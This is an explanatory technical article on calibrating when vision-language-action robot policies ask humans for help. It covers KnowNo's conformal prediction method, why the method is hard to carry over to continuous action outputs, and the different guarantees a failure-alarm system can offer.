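# Calibrated requests for help in end-to-end vision-language-action robot policies

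## Robot policies, requests for help, and calibration over a list of options

A robot policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. In a help request, the policy stops and hands the decision to a person, who picks an option, corrects the movement or takes over the controls. The hard part is deciding when to ask. Asking before every movement saves no one any work, but a robot that never asks will sometimes do something damaging, such as heating a metal bowl in a microwave. Calibrating the request means setting the rule for asking so that a stated error rate holds, for example that the robot, counting the help it gets, fails at no more than 15% of its tasks.

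The best-known method for calibrating a robot's requests for help is KnowNo, from 2023. It works on robots whose planner picks from a short list of written steps. Many current robots have no such list because they run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to motor commands.

### How a VLA controls a robot

To make a VLA, developers take a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, treat the resulting policy $\pi$ as a probability distribution over the robot's next movements, given what it observes at time $t$:

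$$A_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_t).$$

The observation $o_t$ consists of one or more camera images, the language instruction, and the robot's state, such as its joint angles. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk, a sequence of $H$ future motor commands predicted at once. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, takes new images, and predicts again. This closed loop repeats until the task succeeds or time runs out. One such attempt is called an episode, or rollout. Most VLAs predict each chunk without any memory of earlier images.

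VLAs differ in how they produce the chunk, which determines what information a help request can use. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a token-based model with 7 billion parameters that represents each action of a robot arm as seven numbers. The developers divided each number's range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin one of the 256 least-used tokens in the underlying language model's vocabulary. OpenVLA therefore predicts a movement one token at a time, as a chatbot predicts text, and does so about six times a second on a consumer graphics card. For every token, it gives a probability for each of the 256 bins.

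Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, built a flow-based VLA instead. It begins with a chunk of pure random noise, 50 actions long, and a network computes the direction in which to shift it:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o_t), \qquad \delta = 0.1.$$

After ten such shifts, the noise has become a smooth movement. Different random starts can produce different movements, so the model can represent several ways of doing the same task. However, the output is a block of real numbers with no readily available probability.

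$\pi_0$ takes 73 milliseconds to make one prediction. The robots then carry out 16 actions (0.8 seconds) or 25 actions (0.5 seconds), depending on the hardware, without using new camera images, so a help request that depends on a new prediction can come only once or twice a second.

Some models fall between the two types. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, can predict all its action tokens in a single pass, but according to *Physical AI* (2026) it then no longer models their joint distribution explicitly. It can also output a single numerical estimate instead of tokens. The model behind *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) was trained jointly on discrete tokens and continuous actions. It also writes intermediate text, as do robots that choose their next step in words before they move. The trend, however, is away from tokens. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues,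 2025) describes a turn towards continuous generation, and Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the current default in frontier systems. A help request built today will therefore probably have to work without token probabilities.

### LIBERO, the usual test bed

Most experiments on help requests for VLAs run in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to study robots that learn one task after another, but VLA researchers now use it mainly to test whether policies complete their tasks. It has 130 tasks, each with an instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Three suites of ten tasks vary one thing at a time. In LIBERO-Spatial the robot must put the right one of two identical bowls on a plate, in LIBERO-Object it must pick up a different object in each task, and in LIBERO-Goal the goal changes while the scene stays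 fixed. The other 100 tasks include ten long ones, and researchers report results on these separately as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

The simulator checks success with a logical formula, for instance that the drawer is open and the bowl is in it. Every episode therefore ends with an unambiguous label that takes almost no effort to produce, which is useful because calibration needs hundreds of these labels.

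The usual protocol is 50 episodes per task, or 500 per suite. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports that under this protocol OpenVLA's success rate varies widely from task to task, and that LIBERO-10 is the hardest suite. Newer models score close to 100%, and the results that Kadam and Parsa collect range from 97.1% to 98.6%. At 97% success, 500 episodes contain about 15 failures, which is very few for training or testing a warning signal that would prompt a request for help.

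The high scores also drop when test conditions change. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell from above 90% to zero on the LIBERO-Goal tasks when objects changed position, while the later $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 38%. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's set-up, such as camera mounts, calibration, control rate and table height. Success pooled over eight models dropped from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle of five severity levels and to 50.9% at the highest. A rule for when to ask for help that was calibrated on undisturbed episodes would have no guarantee on disturbed ones.

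Another limit of LIBERO for studying requests for help is that each instruction has one definite goal, so most failures occur in carrying out a clear request. KnowNo addresses the opposite case, in which the robot could carry out any of several steps but the request does not specify which.

### KnowNo: a question with five options

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot in a kitchen with a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. A person tells the robot to place the bowl in the microwave. A large language model plans the next step, and a separate controller turns that step into motion. KnowNo, the paper's method, sits between the planner and the controller.

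1. The program describes the scene in text, normally from the output of an object detector, and adds the instruction.
2. The language model, given a few worked examples, writes four candidate next steps. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
3. A second prompt lists the options and requests the letter of the correct one. The program reads off the probability that the model assigns to each of the five letters as its next token.
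4. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The options that remain form the prediction set.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. In every other case it asks the person to choose.

In the bowl example, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.41 to putting the metal bowl there. It assigns 0.08 to putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin and 0.03 to putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin. Two options are above the threshold of 0.21, so the robot asks which bowl to put in the microwave. The most probable option was correct, but its margin over the second was only 0.03.

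The method uses the probability of each option's letter because the probability of a full sentence is a product over its words, so a long sentence scores low whatever its merits. Ren and colleagues compared the two approaches. On instructions with a vague number in them ("a few blocks"), where the options varied most in length, calibrating on sentence probabilities made the robot ask for help every time and left an average of 4.06 options, compared with 79% of the time and 2.17 options when calibrating on letters.

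### Where the threshold comes from

The 0.21 comes from split conformal prediction, a general technique described in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). The technique starts with any score that measures how badly an answer fits an input. It computes this score on held-out examples with known answers, called the calibration set, and finds a suitable quantile of the scores. For a new input, it keeps every answer whose score is no higher than that quantile.

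In KnowNo the calibration set consists of $N$ scenarios in which somebody has marked the right option. Write $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ for the probability that the language model gives to the right option $y_i$ in scenario $x_i$. The nonconformity score is what is missing from 1:

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}.$$

A high score means that the model gave the right answer little credit. For a tolerated error rate $\epsilon$, the quantile $\hat q$ is the score with rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, and the prediction set for a new scenario is

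$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}.$$

The threshold of 0.21 is $1-\hat q$, so $\hat q$ in the bowl example is 0.79.

Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and, in several experiments, an error rate of 15%. Since $401 \times 0.85 = 340.85$, which rounds up to 341, the threshold is 1 minus the 341st smallest of the 400 scores. Barring ties, the right option reached this threshold in 341 of the 400 calibration scenarios.

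The formula uses 401 rather than 400 because it counts the new scenario along with the 400 calibration scenarios. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 possible ranks. The chance that its score is no larger than the 341st smallest calibration score is therefore 341/401, or 85.04%. Using the 340th would give 84.79%, just below 85%. This chance is the coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer. The argument requires only that the scenarios be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones would not change their joint distribution.

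The guarantee would hold even if the language model's probabilities were random noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, but the prediction sets would be large and useless. A robot that relies on a poor score will therefore ask for help very often.

The 85% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might draw, but the developer draws only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that, for a fixed rank, the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 400 scenarios and the 341st smallest score, close to half of all calibration sets give true coverage slightly under 85%, and about one in a hundred gives coverage below 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate at a stricter error rate than the one they promise, chosen so that the promise holds for 99% of calibration sets. Under their formula, promising 85%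 coverage from 400 scenarios means taking the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, which amounts to calibrating at an error rate of about 11%. This lowers the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often.

Ren and colleagues turn coverage, which is a statement about sets, into a statement about tasks by considering three cases. If the set contains only the right option, the robot does the right thing. If it contains the right option among others, the person picks it. The robot fails only when the set lacks the right option, and calibration has bounded how often that happens.

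### Tasks with several steps

Most tasks take more than one step, and the argument so far does not apply directly to them. The robot's observations at step three depend on its actions at steps one and two, so the steps within an episode are not exchangeable.

One could calibrate each step separately and add up the errors, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. With a 15% error rate at each of five steps, as many as 75% of episodes could fail. To keep the total at 15%, each step can have an error rate of only 3%. The threshold then moves to the 389th of 400 calibration scores, where it depends on about a dozen extreme examples. Beyond 60 steps, 400 examples are too few to set a threshold.

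Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole episodes instead. Each calibration episode gets a single number, the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step:

$$\hat f(x)_y = \min_t \hat f(x^t)_{y^t}.$$

An episode whose right steps had probabilities 0.90, 0.35 and 0.60 is scored 0.35, the lowest of the three. The rest of the calibration is as before, with episodes in place of single decisions, and at run time the robot applies the resulting threshold at every step. A new episode's lowest probability is above the threshold exactly when the prediction set contains the right option at every step. The 15% therefore applies to the whole episode, however many steps it has. The steps can depend on one another, because only the episodes need to be exchangeable. If the robot takes a wrong step and so ends up in situations unlike those in the calibration set, the episode already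 counts as a failure.

Because the hardest step sets an episode's score, longer episodes tend to have lower scores, which lowers the threshold. The robot applies that same low threshold at easy steps, where it includes options that a person would dismiss at once. Later work such as *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes the planner with conformal prediction in mind, still scores each mission by its worst step.

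### What KnowNo achieved

The first experiments used a simulated arm to move blocks and bowls on a table, following instructions that were vague about an object's name, a number or a direction. Each method had 200 trials per setting and a target of 85%, and KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It asked for help in 18% of cases with vague names, 69% with vague directions and 79% with vague numbers.

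The main baseline, Simple Set, uses the same letter probabilities without calibration. It adds options in order of decreasing probability until their total probability passes a chosen level. For the tests on real robots, Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to plan correctly as often as KnowNo, so that they could compare how many questions each method needed. In the first test, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's preferences, which were only partly stated (target 75%, 50 trials). In the second, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen (target 85%).

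| Test | Rule | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting food | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

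Calibration lowered the rate of asking for help by 14 percentage points in both tests (measured per step in the sorting test), and asking itself made a large difference to success. The plan rates match the theory's predictions, but with 50 trials the standard error is about six points, too large to reveal a modest shortfall. The ask rates are high partly because the scenarios were deliberately filled with ambiguity. In a further test with two arms, where every instruction was ambiguous, the robot asked 92% of the time.

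The guarantee held even with a weaker language model. GPT-3.5 had a marked bias towards the letters D and E, but its plans in the kitchen scenarios were still correct 87% of the time. It achieved this by asking for help more often, in 86% of the scenarios rather than 67%.

A later benchmark, *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), produced less favorable results. It has 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one ambiguous and one clear in each pair, and its scenes contain many more objects than KnowNo's three or four. Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, two other conformal methods and two simple baselines on four language models. All the methods struggled, and they concluded that a language model's output probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. The coverage theorem holds even when the scores are bad, so a robot can meet its error rate and still ask about clear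 instructions while acting on ambiguous ones.

### What the guarantee assumes

In the kitchen experiments, plans were correct in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, well under the 85% target, so about one correct plan in eight failed in execution. The guarantee assumes that a low-level controller can carry out whatever step the planner picks. For most of the kitchen tasks, that controller was RT-1, an end-to-end learned policy and a forerunner of today's VLAs. KnowNo did not calibrate this controller, which is the part of the system that corresponds to a VLA. Ren and colleagues name this assumption about the controller as their primary limitation, along with the assumption that the text description of the scene includes every relevant object.

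The method also relies on the person answering correctly. The person must choose the right option if the set contains it and stop the robot if it does not. In multi-step tasks where several options are acceptable, the proof also requires the person to pick the acceptable option that the model ranked highest, so Ren and colleagues show the options in ranked order. They do not model human error.

New scenarios must be exchangeable with the calibration scenarios. This was true in the experiments because the same generator produced both, using fixed lists of objects and instruction types. The scenarios a robot encounters in a home don't come from such a generator, so they may not be exchangeable with the calibration scenarios.

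Calibration also requires a person to label the correct option in each scenario. For tasks with several steps, they have to do this at every step, along a path where all the earlier steps were also correct. This takes little work when the options are five short sentences.

This procedure requires a finite list of options that is certain to contain a right answer. Here the list has five sentences, and "an option not listed here" guarantees that one of them is right. A flow-based VLA outputs 50 continuous motor commands, so the program has no separate options to label with letters.

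## Why the method does not carry over directly to continuous actions

KnowNo's planner chooses among five sentences. A flow-based VLA that controls one arm might output a chunk of 50 commands, each with three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper, or 350 numbers in all. Almost every step of KnowNo's argument relies on a property of the five sentences that the 350 numbers lack.

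### No list, no letters

A developer could create a finite list of possible actions by dividing the range of each number in a command into 256 bins, as OpenVLA does. One command then has $256^7$, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$, possible values, and a whole chunk has about $10^{843}$. Nearly all of these would be useless jerks of the arm, and many of the useful movements would differ from one another by only a fraction of a millimeter.

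Conformal prediction also works for continuous outputs, where the prediction set is a region, such as "between 3 and 5 cm to the left", instead of a list of options. But KnowNo lets the robot act alone only if exactly one option remains. A region of any width contains infinitely many actions, so under this rule the robot would ask for help every time. The developer has to limit the size of the region instead, and conformal theory does not link that size to failure.

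It is also hard for a robot to ask a person to choose from a region. A person can choose between a plastic bowl and a metal one, but can't pick out the right point in a 350-dimensional box by looking at it.

Flow-based policies also have no counterpart to the letter probabilities. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that these policies have no mechanism for quantifying confidence in their predictions. A continuous distribution gives any exact movement a probability of zero. Its density can rank movements, but the value of a density changes with the units of measurement.

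Token-based models do have probabilities, and *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tried something close to KnowNo on $\pi_0$-FAST, a variant of $\pi_0$ that writes each chunk as a varying number of tokens. It computed the entropy of the token predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and calibrated a threshold so that the robot would miss at most 20% of the steps at which it needed help. An annotator had marked these steps by judging whether the predicted action advanced the task.

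In 160 episodes with a real arm in a toy kitchen, the threshold flagged 82% of the marked steps, which met the guarantee. However, it did so by flagging too many steps. Only 32% of the flagged steps were marked, so about two in three requests for help would have been unnecessary.

### Two good grasps and one wrong mug

Suppose a pot has two handles, one 10 cm left of center and one 10 cm right, and either is a good place to grasp it. The policy has learned both grasps, and half its sampled actions go to each handle. The average of the samples is the center of the pot, where there is no handle, so an interval around the average must reach 10 cm each way to contain any action the policy would take. If the developer had told the robot to ask for help whenever the interval is wider than 5 cm, it would ask here, although either grasp would succeed.

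Now suppose another robot must fetch the red mug and always reaches for the blue one. Its samples agree to within half a centimeter, so the interval is 1 cm wide. The robot never asks for help and fails every time. The width of the interval measures only how much the policy's samples vary, so a narrow interval does not mean the action is correct.

Calibrating against an expert's actions solves only part of this. If the robot reaches for the wrong mug in 5% of the calibration examples, an interval that must contain the expert's action 90% of the time can miss it in all of those examples and stay narrow. A prediction set in two small pieces, one at each handle, would represent the options for the pot better than one wide interval, but it would still contain two options, so KnowNo's rule would make the robot ask which handle to use even though either would work.

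Researchers disagree about how often real policies face two separate clusters of good actions. *MARS Policy* (2026) describes tasks in which one observation allows several valid actions, but only at certain moments. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) looked for such clusters by sampling actions from flow-based policies at moments chosen to be as ambiguous as possible, and did not find them. In Push-T, for example, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, they sampled at a point where going round the left or the right side is equally good, and all the sampled paths went to the same side.

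They also had the robot execute the average of 64 samples, which would ruin the grasp in the pot example. Success fell only from 97% to 95% in Push-T, from 99% to 97% in a kitchen task, and from 80% to 76% in a tool-hanging task. False alarms of the two-handle kind are therefore probably rarer than the example suggests, at least on common benchmarks. The result also makes a narrow interval less reassuring, since a policy's samples may agree only because it has learned only one way to act.

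### An uncertain action that does not matter

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give an example with just two steps. At each step the robot chooses between actions $a$ and $a'$. At the first step, $a'$ earns a reward of 1 and $a$ earns nothing. At the second step neither action earns anything, and the episode counts as a success if the total reward is at least 1. An expert always picks $a'$ at the first step and tosses a coin at the second. A policy that copies the expert perfectly has these probabilities:

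$$\pi(a' \mid s_0) = 1, \qquad \pi(a' \mid s_1) = 0.5, \qquad P(\text{success}) = 1.$$

The policy is optimal and never fails. Its probabilities are also perfectly calibrated as predictions of what the expert will do, but at the second step it gives each of the two actions a probability of 50%. With KnowNo's threshold of 0.21 from the bowl example, the prediction set would include both actions, and the robot would ask for help in every episode.

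The same thing can happen with a real gripper. While the arm moves with nothing in its grasp, whether the gripper is open or closed makes no difference. If the demonstrators opened and closed it at random, the policy will be uncertain about an irrelevant number.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also measured how well raw action probabilities separate failed episodes from successful ones. They used the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a worse score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 50%. Across three token-based models, in simulation and on real robots, simple summaries such as the average probability or average entropy scored between 40% and 63%. The probabilities do contain useful information, because a small network trained on them and the outcomes of past episodes scored between 57% and 88%.

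These results are evidence against using action uncertainty directly to decide when to ask for help. A policy can be uncertain about something irrelevant, or confident in an action that is wrong. A developer can measure how often each happens only with data on which episodes succeeded.

### Errors that grow and actions that change the next image

A KnowNo planner fails by choosing a wrong sentence at a moment one can identify afterwards, whereas a VLA often fails by drifting. Karli and colleagues list misalignment and compounding control errors among the reasons KnowNo does not apply directly. Suppose the gripper is 1 mm off course and the error grows by 10% with every command. The error passes 1 cm after 25 commands and 10 cm after 49, which is within a single chunk, even though no command was clearly the wrong one.

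*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when a policy imitates continuous actions, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system dampens disturbances by itself. With discrete actions, the error grows at most polynomially. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic policies and those that add the same noise in every state. In the paper's simulations, policies that generate actions from noise did better, and executing actions in chunks helped further. Modern VLAs do both, so the theorem shows how badly small errors can compound but does not predict that they will in $\pi_0$.

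Feedback also complicates calibration. KnowNo scores each calibration episode by its worst step. To do the same for a VLA, someone would have to mark the correct chunk at every prediction. $\pi_0$ predicts a chunk every 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, so a one-minute episode has 75 to 120 of them. The episode's score would come from the worst-scoring chunk, which might be one where the gripper is idle. Developers can more easily record whether the whole episode succeeded.

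Help also changes the robot's path. When a person picks the right sentence in KnowNo, the robot continues along the kind of path that the calibration episodes followed, where every earlier step was right. But if a person takes over an arm and then returns control to the policy, the gripper may be in a position that never occurred in the calibration episodes. Episodes recorded without a helper don't show how the policy behaves after a takeover.

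### Conformal sets over actions

Researchers have built conformal sets for continuous actions, with valid guarantees. Those guarantees cover the distance between an action and what some person did or intended.

*Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) studies robot arms that people steer with a joystick. A network must turn the joystick's two numbers into the seven joint velocities the user intends. The method, adaptive conformal quantile regression, has the network predict a range as well as a best guess $\hat a_t$. For a target of 90%, the ends of the range are the 5th and 95th percentiles of each velocity. The network learns the 95th percentile from a loss that penalizes guessing too low 19 times as heavily as guessing too high.

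A learned range can be wrong, so the method stretches or shrinks it by a factor $\lambda_t$:

$$C_t = \left[\hat a_t - \lambda_t \Delta_t^-,\;\; \hat a_t + \lambda_t \Delta_t^+\right].$$

Here $\Delta_t^-$ and $\Delta_t^+$ are the distances from the best guess to the two ends of the range. For each past input, the program computes the smallest factor that would have made the range contain all seven intended velocities. It then takes $\lambda_t$ as the quantile of these factors at level $1-\alpha_t$, and after every step it adjusts the error rate $\alpha_t$:

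$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + 0.005\,(0.1 - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed the intended action and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens later ranges, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one step in ten is a miss.

This guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it applies only in the long run. With these settings, the share of misses after $T$ steps lies within $181/T$ of the 10% target. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for an episode shorter than 181 steps, and narrowing the margin to one percentage point takes 18,100 steps. The update also requires the intended action after every step, which a robot working alone cannot learn.

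In one test, half the training demonstrations showed a cup grasped by its lip and half by its handle. For a new user who preferred the lip, the uncalibrated ranges contained the intended action 52.7% of the time and the calibrated ones 92.6%. The ranges were widest at the start and at the grasp, where preferences differed, so asking the user at those points would have been useful.

In another test, one user recorded all the demonstrations and always grasped the handle. The ranges were widest while the arm crossed free space, where that user's movements were less precise, and narrowest at the grasp, where precision matters. A robot that asked for help whenever the range was wide would have interrupted its user during the easy part. Zhao and colleagues state that their method detects both kinds of uncertainty but cannot tell them apart.

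Such ranges are difficult to scale up to a chunk. If each of 350 numbers had its own range and the developer divided a 10% error rate among them, each range could miss only 0.03% of the time. Setting the threshold for even one range at that rate takes at least 3,499 calibration examples.

Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, avoid this by bounding a single distance. They first published the system as ReconVLA and described it as giving intervals for "action tokens". However, their main test model is $\pi_0$, which has no discrete action tokens, and the bound applies to a whole seven-number action. It works as follows:

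1. The program runs $\pi_0$ on situations from expert demonstrations and records the distance $d = \lVert \hat a - a^{\text{expert}} \rVert$ between each sampled action and the expert's.
2. A small network $f$ learns to predict the 90th percentile of $d$ from the sampled action and the policy's internal state $z$.
3. On held-out examples, the program finds the offset $q$ that makes $d \le f(z,\hat a) + q$ hold 90% of the time.
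4. While the robot runs, the program samples ten actions and executes the one with the lowest bound.

In the ReconVLA experiments on LIBERO-Object, with 30 trials for each of ten tasks, this selection raised success from 56% to 73%. Executing the average of the ten samples gave 66%, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that averaging does little harm. In one task, picking up the milk, selection lowered success from 60% to 47%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the network may have assigned high uncertainty to actions the task required.

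The conformal step cannot explain the improvement. The program adds the same $q$ to all ten bounds, which does not change their order, so it would execute the same action without calibration.

The 90% is the probability that one sampled action's distance from one expert action is within the bound, under the conditions of the calibration data. It does not hold for the action the program selects, because picking the lowest of ten bounds favors those that happen to be too low. It also does not apply to a whole trajectory or to task success. In the pot example, a sample at the right handle is 20 cm from an expert action at the left one, so a valid 90% bound would have to be 20 cm even though the sampled action works.

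In KnowNo, coverage leads to success because a person picks the right option from the set. Nobody picks from a set of continuous actions. The robot executes its own sample, even though the expert's action may well be in the set.

The bound can still be useful as an uncalibrated warning. Across 600 episodes with $\pi_0$, 259 of which failed, it separated failures from successes with a ROC-AUC of 88%. A much simpler measure, how unsteadily the predicted motion accelerates, also reached 88%.

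### Three sources of trouble

A robot may need help because the instruction is ambiguous, because the policy can't do the task, or because the surroundings are unfamiliar. Suppose a robot is told to put the mug on the shelf. If there are two mugs, it may be able to move either, and a person only needs to say which one. If there is one mug and the gripper regularly slips off its rim, answering a question won't help, and someone has to correct the movement or take over. If someone has moved the camera since training, the policy may locate objects incorrectly, and a person might move the camera back or take over.

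These sources can occur together, and a single uncertainty score does not show which one is present. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes variation among sampled actions mainly to aleatoric uncertainty, the variability inherent in the task and the demonstrations, which more training would not remove. Gaps in what the policy has learned are epistemic uncertainty, and samples from one fixed model may agree closely despite these gaps. Sampling is therefore better suited to detecting ambiguity, such as two mugs, than to detecting that a policy is confidently wrong.

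Unfamiliar surroundings are the hardest case for calibration, because the threshold loses its guarantee just when the policy becomes unreliable. Lyu and colleagues use a separate monitor for this case, which measures how far the robot's current state is from the states in the demonstrations, allowing for how much each quantity normally varies. In the ReconVLA experiments, the monitor separated $\pi_0$'s failures from its successes with a ROC-AUC of 92%, better than the action bound. That version used only the pose of the arm and gripper, which doesn't include the objects on the table. The revised version uses the policy's internal state, which also depends on the camera images and the instruction.

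## Deciding what the request for help should guarantee

A developer has to decide which error rate to control before calibrating a VLA's requests for help. Researchers use "calibrated" for at least five different guarantees. A robot can meet some of them while failing others, and checking different guarantees requires different data.

### One hundred made-up episodes

Suppose a robot puts away mugs. Before it moves, a planner works out which mugs the person might mean and, if more than one is plausible, asks which one, as in KnowNo. A VLA then carries out the movement. A failure predictor trained on past episodes estimates the chance that the VLA will succeed. For simplicity, it makes one estimate per episode, either 80% or 30%. At 30%, the robot calls a helper, who takes over the arm. The developer runs every episode twice in a simulator from the same starting point, once without the helper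 and once with the helper available.

| Result without the helper | Estimated chance of success | Robot calls helper | Episodes | Right mug in the prediction set | Failures with helper available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80% | No | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Success | 30% | Yes | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Failure | 30% | Yes | 14 | 13 | 2 |
| Failure | 80% | No | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| Total | | | 100 | 92 | 19 |

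### The right option is in the set

This is KnowNo's promise, coverage. For a right option $y$ and a prediction set $C(x)$,

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

If the developer asked for 90% coverage, the robot meets that target with 92%. But coverage does not guarantee that the movement will succeed, and in 22 of the 92 covered episodes the VLA would still fail without the helper. Coverage also does not limit the size of the set, so a robot that lists every mug and asks every time would still meet the target.

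### A successful episode rarely triggers an alarm

Let $s_t$ be a failure score at time $t$ and $h$ the threshold above which the robot asks for help. A bound on false alarms is

$$P\big(\max_t s_t \ge h \mid \text{success without help}\big) \le \alpha.$$

The robot called the helper in 6 of the 70 episodes that would have succeeded anyway, or 8.6%, which is within a 10% limit on unnecessary calls. It would also meet this limit if it never called the helper, because the limit does not restrict missed failures.

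*SAFE* (2025) makes this promise for a failure predictor that reads a VLA's internal state. It also describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$, which does not follow. How often an alarm is right depends on how often the policy fails, as Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, show with Bayes' rule:

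$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\rho\, d}{\rho\, d + (1-\rho)\, a}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of episodes that fail, $d$ the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and $a$ the false-alarm rate. In the table, 14 of the 20 calls were for episodes that would have failed, so 70% of the alarms were right. If a policy fails in only 3% of episodes, and its predictor flags every failure and 10% of successes, then in 1,000 episodes it flags 30 failures and 97 successes. Only 24% of its alarms are right, far below the 90% one might expect from the term "nominal confidence".

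### A step that needs help is rarely missed

A bound on misses is conditional on help being needed:

$$P\big(\text{no request at step } t \mid \text{step } t \text{ needs help}\big) \le \beta.$$

Suppose each of the 30 episodes that would fail has exactly one step at which the helper could save it, so that counting steps and counting episodes give the same result. The robot missed 16 of the 30, or 53%, which is far above a limit of 20%.

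A robot that always asks for help meets any limit on missed failures, as Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) note in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, a study of warnings for drivers and for a grasping robot. They also prove that with too little data, a valid warning rule must come close to always asking. Given $T$ examples of unsafe situations and a limit $\beta$ on the miss rate, any rule that uses only the ranking of the scores and meets the limit for every distribution has a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(T+1)\beta$. With nine recorded failures and a 5% limit, such a rule would give a warning in at least half of all safe situations.

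If the developer limits only the share of all predictions that are wrong, to avoid choosing between the two kinds of error, the predictor can miss every failure. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one episode in eight fails and the robot's observations never make failure more likely than success. The predictor with the fewest errors then always predicts success and is right 87.5% of the time.

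A bound on misses must also specify how early a request has to come. The drone in Farid and colleagues' experiments needs about half a second to stop, so its predictor has to warn ten camera images before a crash.

### A stated 80% means 80%

A predictor's confidence is calibrated if, among all the moments at which it states a probability $p$, the share of episodes that end in success is $p$:

$$P\big(\text{success without help} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p\big) = p.$$

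The predictor in the table is perfectly calibrated on these episodes. Of the 80 episodes for which it predicted an 80% chance of success, 64 succeeded, and of the 20 for which it predicted 30%, 6 did. The 16 missed failures are consistent with this because one in five of the episodes given an 80% chance should fail, but the predictions don't identify which ones.

A predictor that output 70% in every episode would also be perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 100 succeed without help, but it would be useless for deciding when to ask. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The score adds a term for poor calibration to one for how uncertain the outcome remains once the prediction is known. The constant 70% scores 0.21, the predictor in the table scores 0.17,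 and a predictor that was always certain and right would score 0. In their experiments, several trained predictors did little or no better than always predicting the average success rate.

### The robot and its helper rarely fail

The promise closest to what an owner wants covers the whole system:

$$P\big(\text{the task fails, with help available}\big) \le \epsilon.$$

The robot in the table failed 19 of 100 tasks with a helper available, which exceeds a 15% limit. It never flagged 16 of these failures. In two others the helper could not save the task, and in one the helper spoiled an episode that would have succeeded. Always asking for help might not bring failures within the limit. If the helper still spoiled one in six episodes that would have succeeded and failed to save one in seven of the others, asking in all 100 would give about 16 failures.

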